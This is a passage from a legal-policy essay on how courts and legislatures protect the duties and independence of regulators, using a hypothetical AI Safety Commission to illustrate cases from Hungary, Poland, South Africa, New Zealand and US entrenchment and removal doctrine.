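The Hungarian case tested whether a government could remove the head of a regulator by reorganising the regulator. András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. Parliament could remove him only on limited grounds and by a two-thirds vote. When the new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, its transitional provisions ended his term, and a new authority replaced his office. The President, on the Prime Minister's proposal, appointed someone else to lead it for nine years.

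Hungary defended the change in *Commission v Hungary* by arguing that the directive protected how a regulator worked and gave no individual a right to stay in post. It also argued that states could choose their own institutional model and that the new authority was independent. Hungary added that Jóri had opposed the new model and had said he would not agree to lead the new authority.

The judges agreed that Hungary could change the model, but did not accept that this justified ending the term early. A supervisor who knew that a reorganisation could remove him at any time might try to please the government, just as one overseen by a minister might. The CJEU also noted that the old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks and that the new one had taken over the old one's files. Hungary should have arranged the transition so that Jóri could finish his term.

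The ruling prevents legislatures in the EU from getting around for-cause protection by abolishing the post of a data protection authority's head and recreating it under another name. It did much less for Jóri himself. His removal cut almost three years from his term, and fewer than six months of it remained when the Court ruled in April 2014. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* took the decision to imply that he should return to office, but the Court did not order this. Hungary had already argued that removing his successor would violate the successor's independence.

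In a 2020 case from Slovakia, the EU Court of Justice held that EU law allows a government to appoint and dismiss the chair of the energy regulator if the regulator's independence is properly guaranteed, according to Agence Europe's *Court states European directive on electricity market does not prohibit a government*.

### The objection that nobody elected the regulators

Germany's main constitutional argument in the 2010 case was about democratic accountability. Voters elect a parliament, parliament holds the government to account, and the government directs the administration. A data protection authority can order a company to delete data or stop using it. If no minister can correct such an order, Germany argued, voters cannot hold anyone responsible for it.

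The CJEU accepted that democracy is a basic principle of EU law and that a regulator free from any parliamentary influence would be "inconceivable". But it saw nothing undemocratic in placing some public bodies outside the ministerial hierarchy, as Germany itself already did. Such bodies must obey the law, and courts can review their decisions. Parliament or the government may appoint their leaders, and parliament may define their powers and require them to report.

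This is a good answer to the claim that independence removes all accountability. It is weaker against the more modest complaint that a regulator may make lawful but unpopular choices, since a court reviewing legality cannot correct them. It also relies on parliament's ability to define the regulator's powers, which is what a regulator worried about losing its duties has most reason to fear. In data protection, the directive limited that danger by listing powers that every authority had to have, including powers to investigate, intervene and bring legal proceedings.

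The objection was stronger in the energy case, because there the Court also restricted what parliament could decide. The Court answered it partly by treating the setting of network charges as a technical assessment of facts. Kaschny and Lavrijssen, in *The Independence of National Regulatory Authorities and the European Union Energy Transition*, dispute this and examine whether a regulator's technical tasks can be separated from political choices. Their doubt seems justified. Network charges affect who pays for new power lines and how quickly companies build them, and engineers cannot settle either question by measurement alone. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty, because it could measure how often a model helps with a dangerous task but would still have to decide how much risk the public should accept.

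The German law firm Becker Büttner Held warned that the Bundesnetzagentur could become a "super-agency" that set and applied its own law. Clean Energy Wire's *European court strengthens independence of German network regulator* reports this criticism and notes that the firm advises energy companies affected by the agency's decisions, and that some of those companies had objected to plans that could reduce their income from network charges. The firm therefore has a motive to criticise the ruling, but Szydło's *Independent Discretion or Democratic Legitimisation* (2012) had raised the conflict between regulators' discretion and national parliaments nine years before the judgment.

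Under EU energy law, a national legislature can still approve an energy regulator's budget, and a government can issue general policy guidelines that do not touch the regulator's own powers and duties, according to a table from the University of Liège (2026). A hostile legislature could therefore cut the regulator's funding instead of its duties. People affected by a regulator's decision must also be able to challenge it before a body independent of any government, according to the judgment quoted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-718/18 / Judgment* (2021).

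### Poland's broadcasting council

Article 213 of Poland's constitution requires the National Broadcasting Council to safeguard freedom of speech, the right to information and the public interest in radio and television, but does not list the powers the Council needs to do this. Under an ordinary law of 1992, the Council took part in appointing the boards of the state-owned broadcasters, and changes to their internal rules required its consent.

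A law of 30 December 2015 ended the Council's role in both and let the minister for the State Treasury choose the boards. The Ombudsman and a group of members of parliament challenged it. They argued that the governing majority wanted direct influence over public media and that parliament had passed the law too quickly.

A year later, five judges of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal unanimously struck down the main changes in *The Act amending the Broadcasting Act K 13/16* (2016). The Tribunal held that the Council could not carry out its constitutional task effectively if it had no say in who ran the public broadcasters or for how long. Parliament had to give the Council a role, but the Tribunal did not specify exactly what that role should be. It also ruled that removing the Council's power to approve changes to the broadcasters' rules was unconstitutional.

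The judges upheld other parts of the law that dropped the competitive recruitment procedure for board members, changed the criteria for candidates, shrank the boards and abolished members' fixed terms. None of these changes stopped the Council from doing its job.

This test protects an office more than Minnesota's test in *Mattson* does. The Polish judges compared the Council's remaining powers with the purpose the constitution gives it and found them inadequate, without having to decide whether the Council had become an empty shell. The test also avoids some of the historical research that American judges rely on, which would make it easier to apply to a new kind of office. It works only if the constitution states a purpose clearly enough for judges to use.

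The Tribunal also reasoned that parliament was free to choose the structure of public broadcasting, but once it had chosen companies wholly owned by the state, it had to give the Council suitable powers over them. By the same logic, a legislature that moved AI development into state-owned laboratories might have to extend an AI regulator's powers to cover them.

The ruling had little practical effect, partly because parliament had already changed the law again. In June 2016 it had transferred the appointments from the minister to a new body, the Council of National Mass Media, which the constitution does not mention. The Constitutional Tribunal therefore stopped reviewing the provisions that the new law had replaced. Its reasoning still applied to the new arrangement, because the Tribunal said that a body created by statute may not prevent a constitutional one from doing its work. IRIS Legal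 Observations, a European bulletin on media law, concluded that Poland would certainly have to amend its rules again. Parliament does not appear to have done so in the following years, and the new council kept making the appointments.

### South Africa's Scorpions and Hawks

The Directorate of Special Operations, known as the Scorpions, investigated corruption and other serious crime from within South Africa's national prosecuting authority. In 2009 the President signed legislation that disbanded it. Its replacement, the Directorate for Priority Crime Investigation, or the Hawks, was part of the police.

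Hugh Glenister, a businessman, challenged the change. The Helen Suzman Foundation, a human rights organisation, supported him, arguing that the new laws breached South Africa's international obligation to have an independent anti-corruption unit. The constitution did not mention the Scorpions or any similar body, so Glenister could not claim that parliament had stripped a constitutional office of its duties.

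In the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Glenister v President of the Republic of South Africa and Others* (2011), he won by five votes to four. Moseneke and Cameron wrote for the majority, which derived the duty in stages:

1. The constitution requires the state to protect the rights in its Bill of Rights, and corruption weakens the state's ability to do so.
2. Courts must consider international law when they interpret those rights, and South Africa had bound itself to treaties that call for independent anti-corruption bodies.
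3. The state therefore cannot take reasonable steps to protect rights unless it has an anti-corruption body with adequate independence.

The majority found that the Hawks did not meet this standard because their members lacked special protection against dismissal and a committee of ministers could set policy guidelines for their work. The majority also considered whether a reasonable member of the public would see the unit as independent, which resembles the CJEU's concern with suspicion of partiality.

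Chief Justice Ngcobo and three colleagues dissented because they thought the legal and institutional safeguards gave the Hawks enough autonomy to prevent undue political interference. The judges therefore disagreed partly about how much independence was enough, and judges who accept the same general duty could easily disagree about that again.

The majority gave parliament 18 months to correct the law, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *State’s Obligation to Establish an Independent Anti-Corruption Body* explains, but did not order it to restore the Scorpions or to keep anti-corruption work out of the police. Parliament passed an amending act in 2012, which Glenister and the foundation also challenged. The Constitutional Court of South Africa struck out parts of that act in *Helen Suzman Foundation v President of the Republic of South Africa* (2014). Mogoeng, one of the four dissenters in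 2011, was by then Chief Justice, and the court described the unit as "constitutionally mandated".

Unlike Poland's parliament, South Africa's responded to the first judgment. But the Scorpions no longer existed, and the dispute over their replacement lasted more than five years. A government may succeed in stopping a particular team's investigations even if it later has to create an independent successor.

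The reasoning would also be hard to apply to AI oversight. The majority relied on treaties that specifically called for independent anti-corruption bodies. A court elsewhere would need a similar commitment on AI oversight and a constitution that gives such commitments weight in how it is interpreted.

### An office, a duty or a level of independence

The courts in these cases protected different things, so each ruling leaves a legislature different options. The table shows how each ruling would apply to the imaginary AI Safety Commission.

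| What the higher law protects | Example | What the legislature may still do | Result for the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named office | Poland's National Broadcasting Council | Change powers that the office does not need for its constitutional task | It keeps whatever powers it needs for its stated purpose, but judges must decide which those are. |
| A reserved duty | Network charges in Germany | Set general principles, redesign the regulator and approve its budget | A ministry cannot take over testing, and parliament cannot exempt a class of models in advance. |
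| A required level of independence | Hungary's data protection supervisor; South Africa's Hawks | Replace the body with another that is independent enough, letting the head finish the term where EU law requires it | The Commission may disappear, but whoever takes over its work must be free from political direction. |

Reserving a duty to a regulator in higher law gives the clearest protection over who holds that duty. The protection applies even if the legislature leaves the regulator with plenty of other work or gives the duty to no rival body. However, the duty must be written into the higher law in advance, and AI regulators' work may change faster than that law. For example, a rule reserving "testing before release" might not cover a model that its developer uses only inside the company.

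A required level of independence adapts more easily because it applies to whatever work the body has. However, a regulator can be fully independent and still have little to do. The EU's data protection directive avoided this problem by requiring independence and also listing minimum powers. The EU's AI Act also requires national authorities to be independent, and the value of that requirement depends partly on what duties the Act reserves for them.

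Naming an office in the constitution helps most when the constitution also states the office's purpose, as Poland's does. This protection lasts only while opponents lack the votes to amend the constitution. Mexico's governing majority had enough votes to abolish several independent bodies by amendment. A duty set by EU law is more secure in that a national majority cannot remove it alone, but the EU's institutions can remove it for every member state at once.

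All these protections also depend on how quickly a court acts and whether the government obeys. Germany's telecommunications case took more than two years from the lawsuit to the judgment. If a legislature exempted a class of AI models from the Commission's tests, developers could release several generations of them in that time. A later ruling could restore the duty to test but leave those releases in place.

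## Whether one legislature can bind the next

In many countries, no EU directive or constitutional provision reserves duties for an AI regulator. The legislature can protect those duties only through an ordinary statute, for instance by requiring a large majority to change them. English and American lawyers have traditionally held that such a clause does not bind the next legislature. Courts in several countries have nonetheless enforced special voting rules, mostly where the rule came from a law that ranked above the legislature.

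### The traditional rule

The English jurist William Blackstone stated the rule in the 1760s: "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." He reasoned that every parliament holds the same absolute authority, so an earlier one cannot be superior to a later one. A. V. Dicey, whose 1885 book became a standard account of the British constitution, wrote that there is "no law that Parliament cannot change". When two statutes conflict and judges cannot reconcile them, the later one prevails.

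Posner and Vermeule argue against the rule that one legislature cannot bind the next, partly on historical grounds. The laws that united England with Scotland, and later Great Britain with Ireland, contained terms that their drafters meant to be permanent. Dicey cited nineteenth-century laws that departed from those terms as proof that Parliament could not bind itself. Posner and Vermeule reply that the two unions had by then outlasted many constitutions. They also note that Blackstone listed his maxim among the rules for interpreting statutes. He may have meant only that judges should follow the later law when the earlier one does not mention its own repeal.

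The US Supreme Court applied the rule to an Ohio law in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879). The law had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, and a later legislature moved the seat to Youngstown. The Court allowed the move because each legislature has the same power over public matters as the one before it.

The usual federal example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932). Congress had acquired land in Washington for Rock Creek Park and declared it "perpetually dedicated" to the public as a park. A later Congress ordered the city's commissioners to build a fire station there, and neighbouring landowners sued to stop them. The Court ruled against the landowners, by nine votes to none according to Ballotpedia's *REICHELDERFER et al. v. QUINN et al. (1932)*. It held that the dedication was one Congress's declaration of policy and did not bind later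 Congresses. The park law had also imposed a charge on nearby land that gained value from the park, but the Court held that this was not a promise to keep the park.

The simplest protection a drafter might try is to call the regulator permanent. Under *Reichelderfer*, that would give the people who rely on the regulator no right to its continued existence. The case does not fully test entrenchment, because the park law never said that repeal would need more votes. Posner and Vermeule think the Court avoided the issue by reading the statute narrowly.

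### Counting the votes

Suppose a chamber of 100 members passes the imaginary AI Safety Commission's founding law. One section requires 67 votes for any law that moves the Commission's testing duty to another body. Some years later, 55 members want to give testing to the trade ministry. The section doesn't require 67 votes for its own repeal, so they can repeal it and transfer the duty on the same day. They may not even need to repeal it first, since a court that always follows the later law could treat the transfer as repealing the section.

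If the drafters make the section self-entrenching, 34 members should be able to block both steps. But the 55 members may still pass the transfer and declare it law. The Commission would then keep its testing duty only if a court, or someone else with authority, refused to treat the transfer as valid.

| Protection in the founding law | Votes needed to move the testing duty |
|---|---|
| None | 51 |
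| A transfer needs 67 votes, but the clause does not protect itself | 51, after repealing the clause |
| A self-entrenching clause, in a country where courts follow the later law | 51 |
| A self-entrenching clause that courts enforce | 67 |

Posner and Vermeule argue that a law passed in breach of a self-entrenching clause is illegal, but they take no position on whether courts should strike it down. Sterk considers this omission a basic flaw that makes their argument incoherent. His criticism is hard to answer in the Commission's case. Developers would have to decide whether to send their models to the Commission or to the ministry, and the theory would give them little help because under it the transfer is illegal but nobody is identified as having the authority to declare it so.

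Legislatures can enforce such rules on themselves, at least for a time. Posner and Vermeule's main example is the US Senate, which requires 60 votes to end debate on most business. Under a second rule, the Senate's rules continue from one Congress to the next unless senators change them as the rules provide, which protects the 60-vote requirement from an ordinary majority. Posner and Vermeule observed in 2002 that later Senates had obeyed. In 2013, however, a majority of senators voted to interpret the requirement as no longer covering most nominations, and in 2017 another majority did the same for Supreme Court nominations. The requirement had held for decades, but both times a sufficiently determined majority got around it without changing the rule's text.

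### The argument for allowing entrenchment

Posner and Vermeule's main practical argument is that legislators sometimes need protection from their own future behaviour. Members of Congress may all agree that the country has too many military bases, yet each expects to fight to keep the base at home. Congress dealt with this by handing the choice to an independent commission, which made reversal harder without forbidding it. Members might similarly agree that dangerous AI models should be subject to halt orders, but expect to object when an order affects a company in their own district.

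They also argue that a ban on entrenchment pushes legislatures towards clumsier ways of committing themselves. Congress can station troops abroad to convince foreign adversaries of its resolve, knowing that a later government will find withdrawal politically difficult. It would send a similar signal by passing a large military budget that needs a two-thirds vote to cut, and some later majorities might prefer inheriting that budget to inheriting the deployment.

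Posner and Vermeule's constitutional argument relies partly on sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date and which Congress may undoubtedly enact. A sunset clause ends a law even if the later Congress does nothing, while an entrenching clause keeps a law in force even if the later Congress votes to repeal it. Posner and Vermeule see both as ways of controlling what later legislatures can do and find no good reason to accept only one.

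The comparison between sunset clauses and entrenched laws leaves out the veto that entrenchment gives a minority. A later majority that dislikes a sunset clause has the extra work of passing the law again, but it can do so with 51 votes. To change an entrenched law, it has to win over members who disagree with it.

### The replies

Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, argue that the original meaning of the US Constitution prohibits entrenchment, where one legislature binds the next. One reason they give is that entrenchment would let Congress make constitutional amendments by majority vote, although Article V sets a much harder procedure. Point of Order's legal blog post *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes their example that a Senate rule prohibiting tax increases and binding later Senates would work exactly like a constitutional ban on tax increases.

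Posner and Vermeule answer that an entrenched statute is a different kind of law. Congress could not use one to expand the government's powers or remove a constitutional right, and an amendment could overturn it. This is correct, but it does not help a later majority acting within Congress's ordinary powers. If 51 of 100 senators entrench a law behind a 67-vote rule, 66 later senators cannot repeal it without amending the Constitution. Both sides also claim support from James Madison, one of the Constitution's main drafters. Posner and Vermeule cite a 1790 letter in which he recognised a class of laws that a legislature could not revoke at will. Rappaport and McGinnis cite other early comments of his as evidence that the drafters adopted the traditional rule.

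*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) also defends the traditional rule. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as binding. According to *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran, 2018), Roberts and Chemerinsky treat a law as entrenched only if it binds a later legislature, and regard the practical obstacles that every law creates as a different matter. Posner and Vermeule's argument depends on treating that difference as small.

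Doran thinks the dispute matters little for Congress. The Constitution lets each house set its own rules of proceeding, so he argues that Congress alone decides whether it has validly passed a law. If a later Congress ignores an earlier one's voting rule and treats the result as law, it is law, so the rule binds only if the later Congress chooses to respect it. Doran also notes that scholars on both sides have found very few examples of real entrenchment in federal statutes. His argument applies only to legislatures that judge their own procedure, and some foreign courts have refused to let a parliament do that.

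Rappaport and McGinnis also offer a compromise on when entrenchment is desirable, as distinct from lawful. They would presume against entrenching a law unless it passed by the same majority needed to repeal it. If changing the Commission's duties requires 67 votes, protecting them in the first place should also require 67. They expect the higher threshold to improve the law, because its supporters have to satisfy more people, and this compensates for the danger of making it hard to repeal. The rule would also prevent a bare majority from locking in its preferences just before losing an election.

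The condition would suit an AI regulator reasonably well. Legislators might agree broadly on strict testing after a serious accident, and that agreement could weaken under years of lobbying. A clause passed by 67 members would preserve the earlier agreement. But in the weeks after an accident, legislators are also most likely to write a rule around the latest danger and miss the next one.

### The democratic objection

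Thomas Jefferson made an extreme version of the objection to binding future legislatures in 1789, when he proposed to Madison that every law should expire after 19 years because one generation has no right to bind another. Madison replied that this would put every property right that depended on those laws in doubt, and cause violent struggles as each expiry date approached. Few people now defend Jefferson's proposal, but someone can object to one legislature binding the next without wanting laws to expire.

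A more careful version of the complaint is that legislatures ought to be equals, but the earlier one has more power. A majority of 51 today may prevent 66 from acting in ten years, even though the 66 have a more recent mandate and know more about how the law has worked. Voters who dislike the rule cannot punish many of the politicians who made it, because they will have retired. Voters can elect a new majority, but it still cannot act, and the minority that blocks it may include the people who profit from the old law.

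Posner and Vermeule answer by returning to their example of an entrenched bicycle ban. Instead of entrenching a ban, a council that wants to keep cyclists out of the park could replace the smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wants cycling may be unwilling to pay for new paths, just as it may lack the two-thirds support needed to lift a ban. Nobody thinks the gravel is undemocratic, even though the earlier council may have laid it purely to frustrate the later one. Current majorities can also sell public land cheaply or destroy a department that took decades to build. In their view, present decisions always constrain future majorities, and entrenchment is another way of doing so.

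The gravel example shows that the objection to the two-thirds rule cannot be merely that it leaves a burden for the future, but it is less successful at showing that the two burdens are the same. The later council can remove the gravel if it is willing to pay, and the cost does not depend on who objects. Under the two-thirds rule, the council's willingness to act is irrelevant because the decision belongs to people who prefer the ban.

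A better answer is that majorities already accept such limits in constitutions, often for good reasons, and that a legislature can reduce the democratic cost through the kind of limit it chooses. Doran reports four kinds that the legal scholar Julian Eule distinguished in 1987. Applied to the Commission, they would look like this:

- Absolute: no later law may ever move the testing duty.
- Procedural: a later law may move it, but only with 67 votes.
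- Transitory: no law may move it for the first six years.
- Preconditional: a law may move it only after a stated event, such as an independent review finding that another body can do the testing as well.

The democratic objection is overwhelming against the absolute clause. It is much weaker against a transitory clause, especially one that passed with 67 votes, because a later majority only has to wait, though six years would be a long time in AI. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) adds a reason for caution in fields that change quickly. Some costs of changing a law are about the same for a small change as for a large one, so updating an outdated law is worthwhile only if the change is major, but entrenchment encourages only minor changes. An entrenched testing law might therefore receive small amendments while its central definition of a dangerous model went out of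 date.

### Rules on how a law must pass

A manner-and-form rule sets the steps or the majority needed to pass a law, not what the law may say. Courts in the British legal tradition have been willing to enforce such rules in circumstances set out in the leading cases.

*Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) concerned a self-entrenching clause. In 1929 the New South Wales parliament passed a law under which a bill to abolish the Legislative Council, its upper house, could not go to the governor for signature until voters had approved it in a referendum. The law applied the same condition to its own repeal. After Labor won the next election, both houses passed two bills without a referendum, one repealing the referendum requirement and the other abolishing the Council. Members of the Council sued to keep the bills from the governor. The Privy Council in London, then the highest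 court for Australian cases, ruled in their favor.

A British statute of 1865 bound the state parliament. It let colonial legislatures change their own constitution, powers and procedure, but only in the "manner and form" that the law in force at the time required. The two-step repeal from the 100-seat example failed in New South Wales because this higher law made the first step unlawful. But the 1865 rule covered only laws about the legislature itself, so it would not have applied to a clause protecting an AI regulator's testing duty.

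South Africa's highest court went further in *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952). The country's founding law, also a British statute, protected the voting rights of non-white voters in the Cape province, which parliament could remove only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. In 1951 the government used ordinary majorities in separate sittings to remove voters then officially classified as Coloured from the common electoral roll. It argued that the old voting rule no longer applied because Britain had given up its power over South Africa's parliament in 1931. The judges unanimously held that independence from Britain had not changed what counted as an act of the South African parliament, and that an act on this subject still required a two-thirds vote in a joint sitting.

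The government then passed a law making parliament itself a court with power to overrule the judges, and the judges struck that down too. In 1955 the government enlarged both the court and the Senate. It filled the Senate with supporters, which gave it the two-thirds majority. Parliament removed the voters from the roll in 1956, and the enlarged court upheld the law the following year. The judges' four years of resistance failed because the majority controlled who sat in the body that had to produce the supermajority. A rule requiring 67 votes is similarly weak if 51 members can add seats to the chamber.

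*Bribery Commissioner v Ranasinghe* (1964) is the closest case to a legislature reassigning a regulator's duties. Ceylon's constitution gave the power to appoint judicial officers to an independent Judicial Service Commission. A 1958 law set up bribery tribunals and let the government choose their members. One tribunal convicted Ranasinghe, who argued that its members had no lawful authority. The constitution allowed amendments only if the Speaker certified that two-thirds of all members of the House had voted for them, and the 1958 law had no such certificate.

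The Privy Council ruled for Ranasinghe, holding that a legislature cannot ignore the lawmaking conditions in the instrument that gives it its power. The judges saw no conflict with parliamentary sovereignty, because Ceylon's parliament could still change the appointment power whenever two-thirds agreed. The decision protected an independent body's duty from an ordinary law, but the duty and the voting rule both came from the constitution.

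These rulings left open whether a parliament with no higher law above it can set such a condition for itself. Several judges touched on this in *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), a challenge to the British ban on hunting with dogs. Parliament had passed the ban under laws of 1911 and 1949 that let the House of Commons override the House of Lords. The challengers argued unsuccessfully that the 1949 law was invalid because the Commons had used the 1911 law to pass it. Lord Steyn remarked that Parliament could redefine itself for a particular purpose, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority, and that later parliaments could not disregard the change. Baroness Hale thought that if Parliament could make some laws easier to pass by removing the need for the Lords' consent, it might well be able to make others harder to pass. Lord Hope restated the traditional view that no parliament can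 entrench a statute.

None of these remarks decided the case, so they do not bind later courts. The judges also discussed a version of the two-step repeal. The 1911 law does not let the Commons use the override to extend a parliament's life beyond five years. Lord Bingham thought the Commons could first use the override to delete that exception, and then use it again to extend its own life. Several of his colleagues disagreed, because the exception would then be worthless. Their approach would protect a clause against repeal even if its drafters forgot to make it self-entrenching, although the judges were discussing an exception to a special procedure and not a limit on Parliament as a whole.

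Israel offers a more direct example of a legislature limiting itself. Posner and Vermeule cite *Bergman v Minister of Finance* (1969) as upholding the power of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, to entrench basic laws against later Knessets. Basic laws deal with the main institutions of government and have a special status, so the decision would be a weak precedent for an ordinary regulatory statute. In some US states, voters can pass an initiative statute that restricts later changes, but only because the state constitution lets them.

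### New Zealand's sixty per cent clause

New Zealand tried to entrench an ordinary policy in 2022. The Labour government's Water Services Entities Bill moved water services from local councils to four new public bodies, and the government wanted to make them hard to privatise. Te Ao Māori News' *three waters bill passes parliament* reports that the minister, Nanaia Mahuta, asked other parties to support a clause requiring 75 per cent of members to approve any sale. The National and ACT parties objected. Labour's members then voted for a Green Party amendment with a lower threshold. The Spinoff's *National blast as ‘undemocratic’ entrenched provision in three waters bill* (2022) explains that, under the amendment, a later parliament could allow privatisation only with the votes of 60 per cent of members or a majority in a referendum.

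New Zealand has no single written constitution that ranks above its statutes. Under its electoral law, a few provisions, including the voting age and the length of a parliament's term, can be changed only with the support of 75 per cent of MPs or a majority in a referendum. The rule does not cover the section that sets it, so a bare majority could repeal that section and then change the voting age. No government has done so since Parliament first adopted the rule in 1956, probably mainly because both large parties accept that the protected provisions should not change without wide support.

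The water clause had much less agreement behind it. National's justice spokesman, Paul Goldsmith, complained that Labour and the Greens had entrenched "a contentious policy position, without any real debate". Constitutional lawyers also criticised it. If a government could entrench its water policy, a later one could entrench its tax policy, and each new majority would inherit policies it could not change.

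Chris Hipkins, who managed the government's business in Parliament, called the clause a "mistake" on 4 December, according to RNZ's *Three Waters* (2022). He still thought it right to protect the assets from sale. But Waatea News' *Three waters entrenchment down the drain* (2022) reports that he said entrenchment usually needs 75 per cent and the government was uncomfortable with the wider consequences. The government asked the committee responsible for Parliament's rules to clarify and strengthen those rules. Mahuta's amendment of 6 December deleted the clause about two weeks after members had added it (New Zealand House of Representatives, *Water Services Entities Bill*, 2022).

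The episode tests Rappaport and McGinnis's condition. New Zealand's parliamentary rules already required an entrenching clause to pass in committee by the same majority that would later be needed to change it. The water clause met this requirement because Labour and the Greens together held about 62 per cent of the seats. They could not reach 75 per cent without National, so they supported a threshold they could reach alone. Requiring the same majority to pass a clause and to change it therefore does little if the sponsors can choose the threshold. The requirement works better with a fixed threshold high enough that the governing parties need some opposition votes.

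Labour lost the support of the Greens, who voted against the final bill because it no longer included the clause entrenching public ownership. Stuff's *Labour stands alone on Three Waters bill* records that only Labour supported it. National and ACT promised to repeal the law and did so in February 2024, after winning the 2023 election, leaving water services with local councils. The clause might not have stopped them, since it restricted selling the new water bodies and the new government wanted to abolish them. Because the clause never became law, no New Zealand court had to decide whether it was binding.

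### Entrenchment without a special voting rule

Levinson and Sachs argue that lawyers worry too much about formal entrenchment, which works through rules on voting and amendment. Politicians can get the same result through functional entrenchment, by changing political conditions so that later politicians do not want to reverse a policy or cannot gather the votes. They can pass policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, change who belongs to the political community (for example, through immigration law or the admission of new states), or give decisions to courts, agencies or international bodies.

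Social Security, the American state pension system, shows how a policy can create its own defenders. Franklin Roosevelt insisted on funding it from workers' payroll contributions, although economists had told him the tax was a poor one. He explained that people who had paid in would feel entitled to their pensions, so "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme. Congress can change Social Security by ordinary legislation, but a member who votes to cut it has to face millions of people who have paid into it all their working lives.

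Doran's main example of what he calls soft entrenchment, a law that makes later change harder without forbidding it, is the Budget Control Act of 2011. The Act set ten years of limits on federal spending and ordered automatic cuts if Congress exceeded them, but Congress relaxed the limits in 2013, 2015 and 2018. The Act had more procedural protections than Social Security but much less political support. Few people had a strong personal interest in keeping the limits, and every member of Congress had programmes that would benefit from loosening them.

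Contracts can also make reversal more expensive. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court described the traditional rule with approval, but held that the government had broken contracts with several financial institutions when Congress changed the law they relied on. Congress could still change the law, but the government had to pay for the breach. A similar contract between the Commission and a testing laboratory would not stop a legislature from closing the programme, though it might make closing it more expensive than keeping it.

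Regulators can help keep a policy in place. The legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn argue that successful social movements sometimes produce "superstatutes", ordinary laws that gain a standing close to that of the constitution. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines their claim and notes that it extends to the administrative system that carries out such laws. Replacing an agency that has issued rules for years disrupts its trained staff and the firms that have arranged their business around its decisions.

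It is odd that courts object only to voting rules if functional entrenchment can be as strong. Levinson and Sachs consider whether formal entrenchment does more harm or is just easier to recognise, and they call the case for treating the two differently "uneasy". Ease of recognition seems the better reason. A judge can read a 67-vote clause and know what it does. To decide whether a pension scheme unfairly burdens future majorities, a judge would have to separate voters who support it on its merits from those the scheme itself won over, and they are often the same people.

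For the Commission, functional entrenchment would mean giving people reasons to defend its work. Insurers might refuse to cover an AI product without a test certificate. Developers that had already paid for testing would not want new competitors to skip it. Foreign governments might admit only certified models. Each of these groups would resist a law abolishing the tests, and the legislature would not need a special majority to create the tests. Industry can build support for a weak regulator in the same way, by making many businesses dependent on quick and undemanding approval.

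These groups would defend the certificate more reliably than they would defend the Commission. An insurer that needs proof of testing may not mind if the trade ministry issues it, and a developer may prefer the ministry if its tests are cheaper. Functional entrenchment could therefore keep AI testing in place for decades but do little to keep it with an independent regulator.

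## What the US Congress can protect after the 2026 ruling on independent agencies

Congress would set the duties of a federal AI regulator, and the President would appoint its leaders. For most of the past century, Congress could limit the President's control over some commissions by allowing their members to be removed only for cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and upheld it for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Neither ruling reduced Congress's power over what an agency does.

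### Congress can still move the duties

The core-function rule that protects state treasurers and auditors does not protect federal regulators, because the federal Constitution does not name a trade commission, a nuclear regulator or an AI office. Congress can freely move such a body's main duty to a Cabinet department.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) confirms that Congress could still take back some or all of the powers it gave the commissions, abolish them, reorganise them, or divide their work among other agencies. The briefing presents these as possible responses for a Congress that thinks the President now has too much power, but a Congress that wanted to weaken a strict AI regulator could use them too.

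### The FTC case

Congress created the FTC in 1914 with five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. Under its founding law, the President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned and dropped out of the case.

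Slaughter won in the trial court because of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 precedent about the same commission. William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, was two years into his term when Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt because it found that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power". In the Court's view, the FTC helped the legislature when it investigated and reported for Congress, and helped the courts when it advised judges on remedies. Congress later created dozens of commissions whose members had similar protection from dismissal.

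In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ended that arrangement by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to a single President and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts reasoned that the President cannot do this alone, so officials have to use his power for him. If the President could not dismiss them, they could use it against his wishes, and voters would not know whom to hold responsible.

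Roberts relied on a 1789 debate, held when the first Congress was creating the first departments. Members deleted a clause that made the foreign secretary "removable by the President" because the wording might suggest that Congress was granting the President a power he already had. Roberts also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court upheld Woodrow Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required.

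Roberts then argued that later cases had left little of *Humphrey's Executor*. The Court had since classified suing lawbreakers and making binding rules as executive work. In 1988 it had said that the FTC's 1935 powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. All that remained was the observation that the President's power of dismissal might not extend to a body with no executive power. "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it," Roberts wrote.

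The FTC was an easy case by that standard. It makes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. Slaughter proposed that courts uphold any reasonable limit on dismissal. Roberts objected that Congress could then put the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department beyond the President's control.

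Slaughter had pointed out that Congress relied on the 1935 ruling when it designed the commissions. Roberts answered that an agency shielded from the President becomes more dependent on Congress, and he quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, made the same point. For-cause protection may therefore leave a regulator more exposed to Congress, which can take away its duties.

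### The dissent and the concurrence

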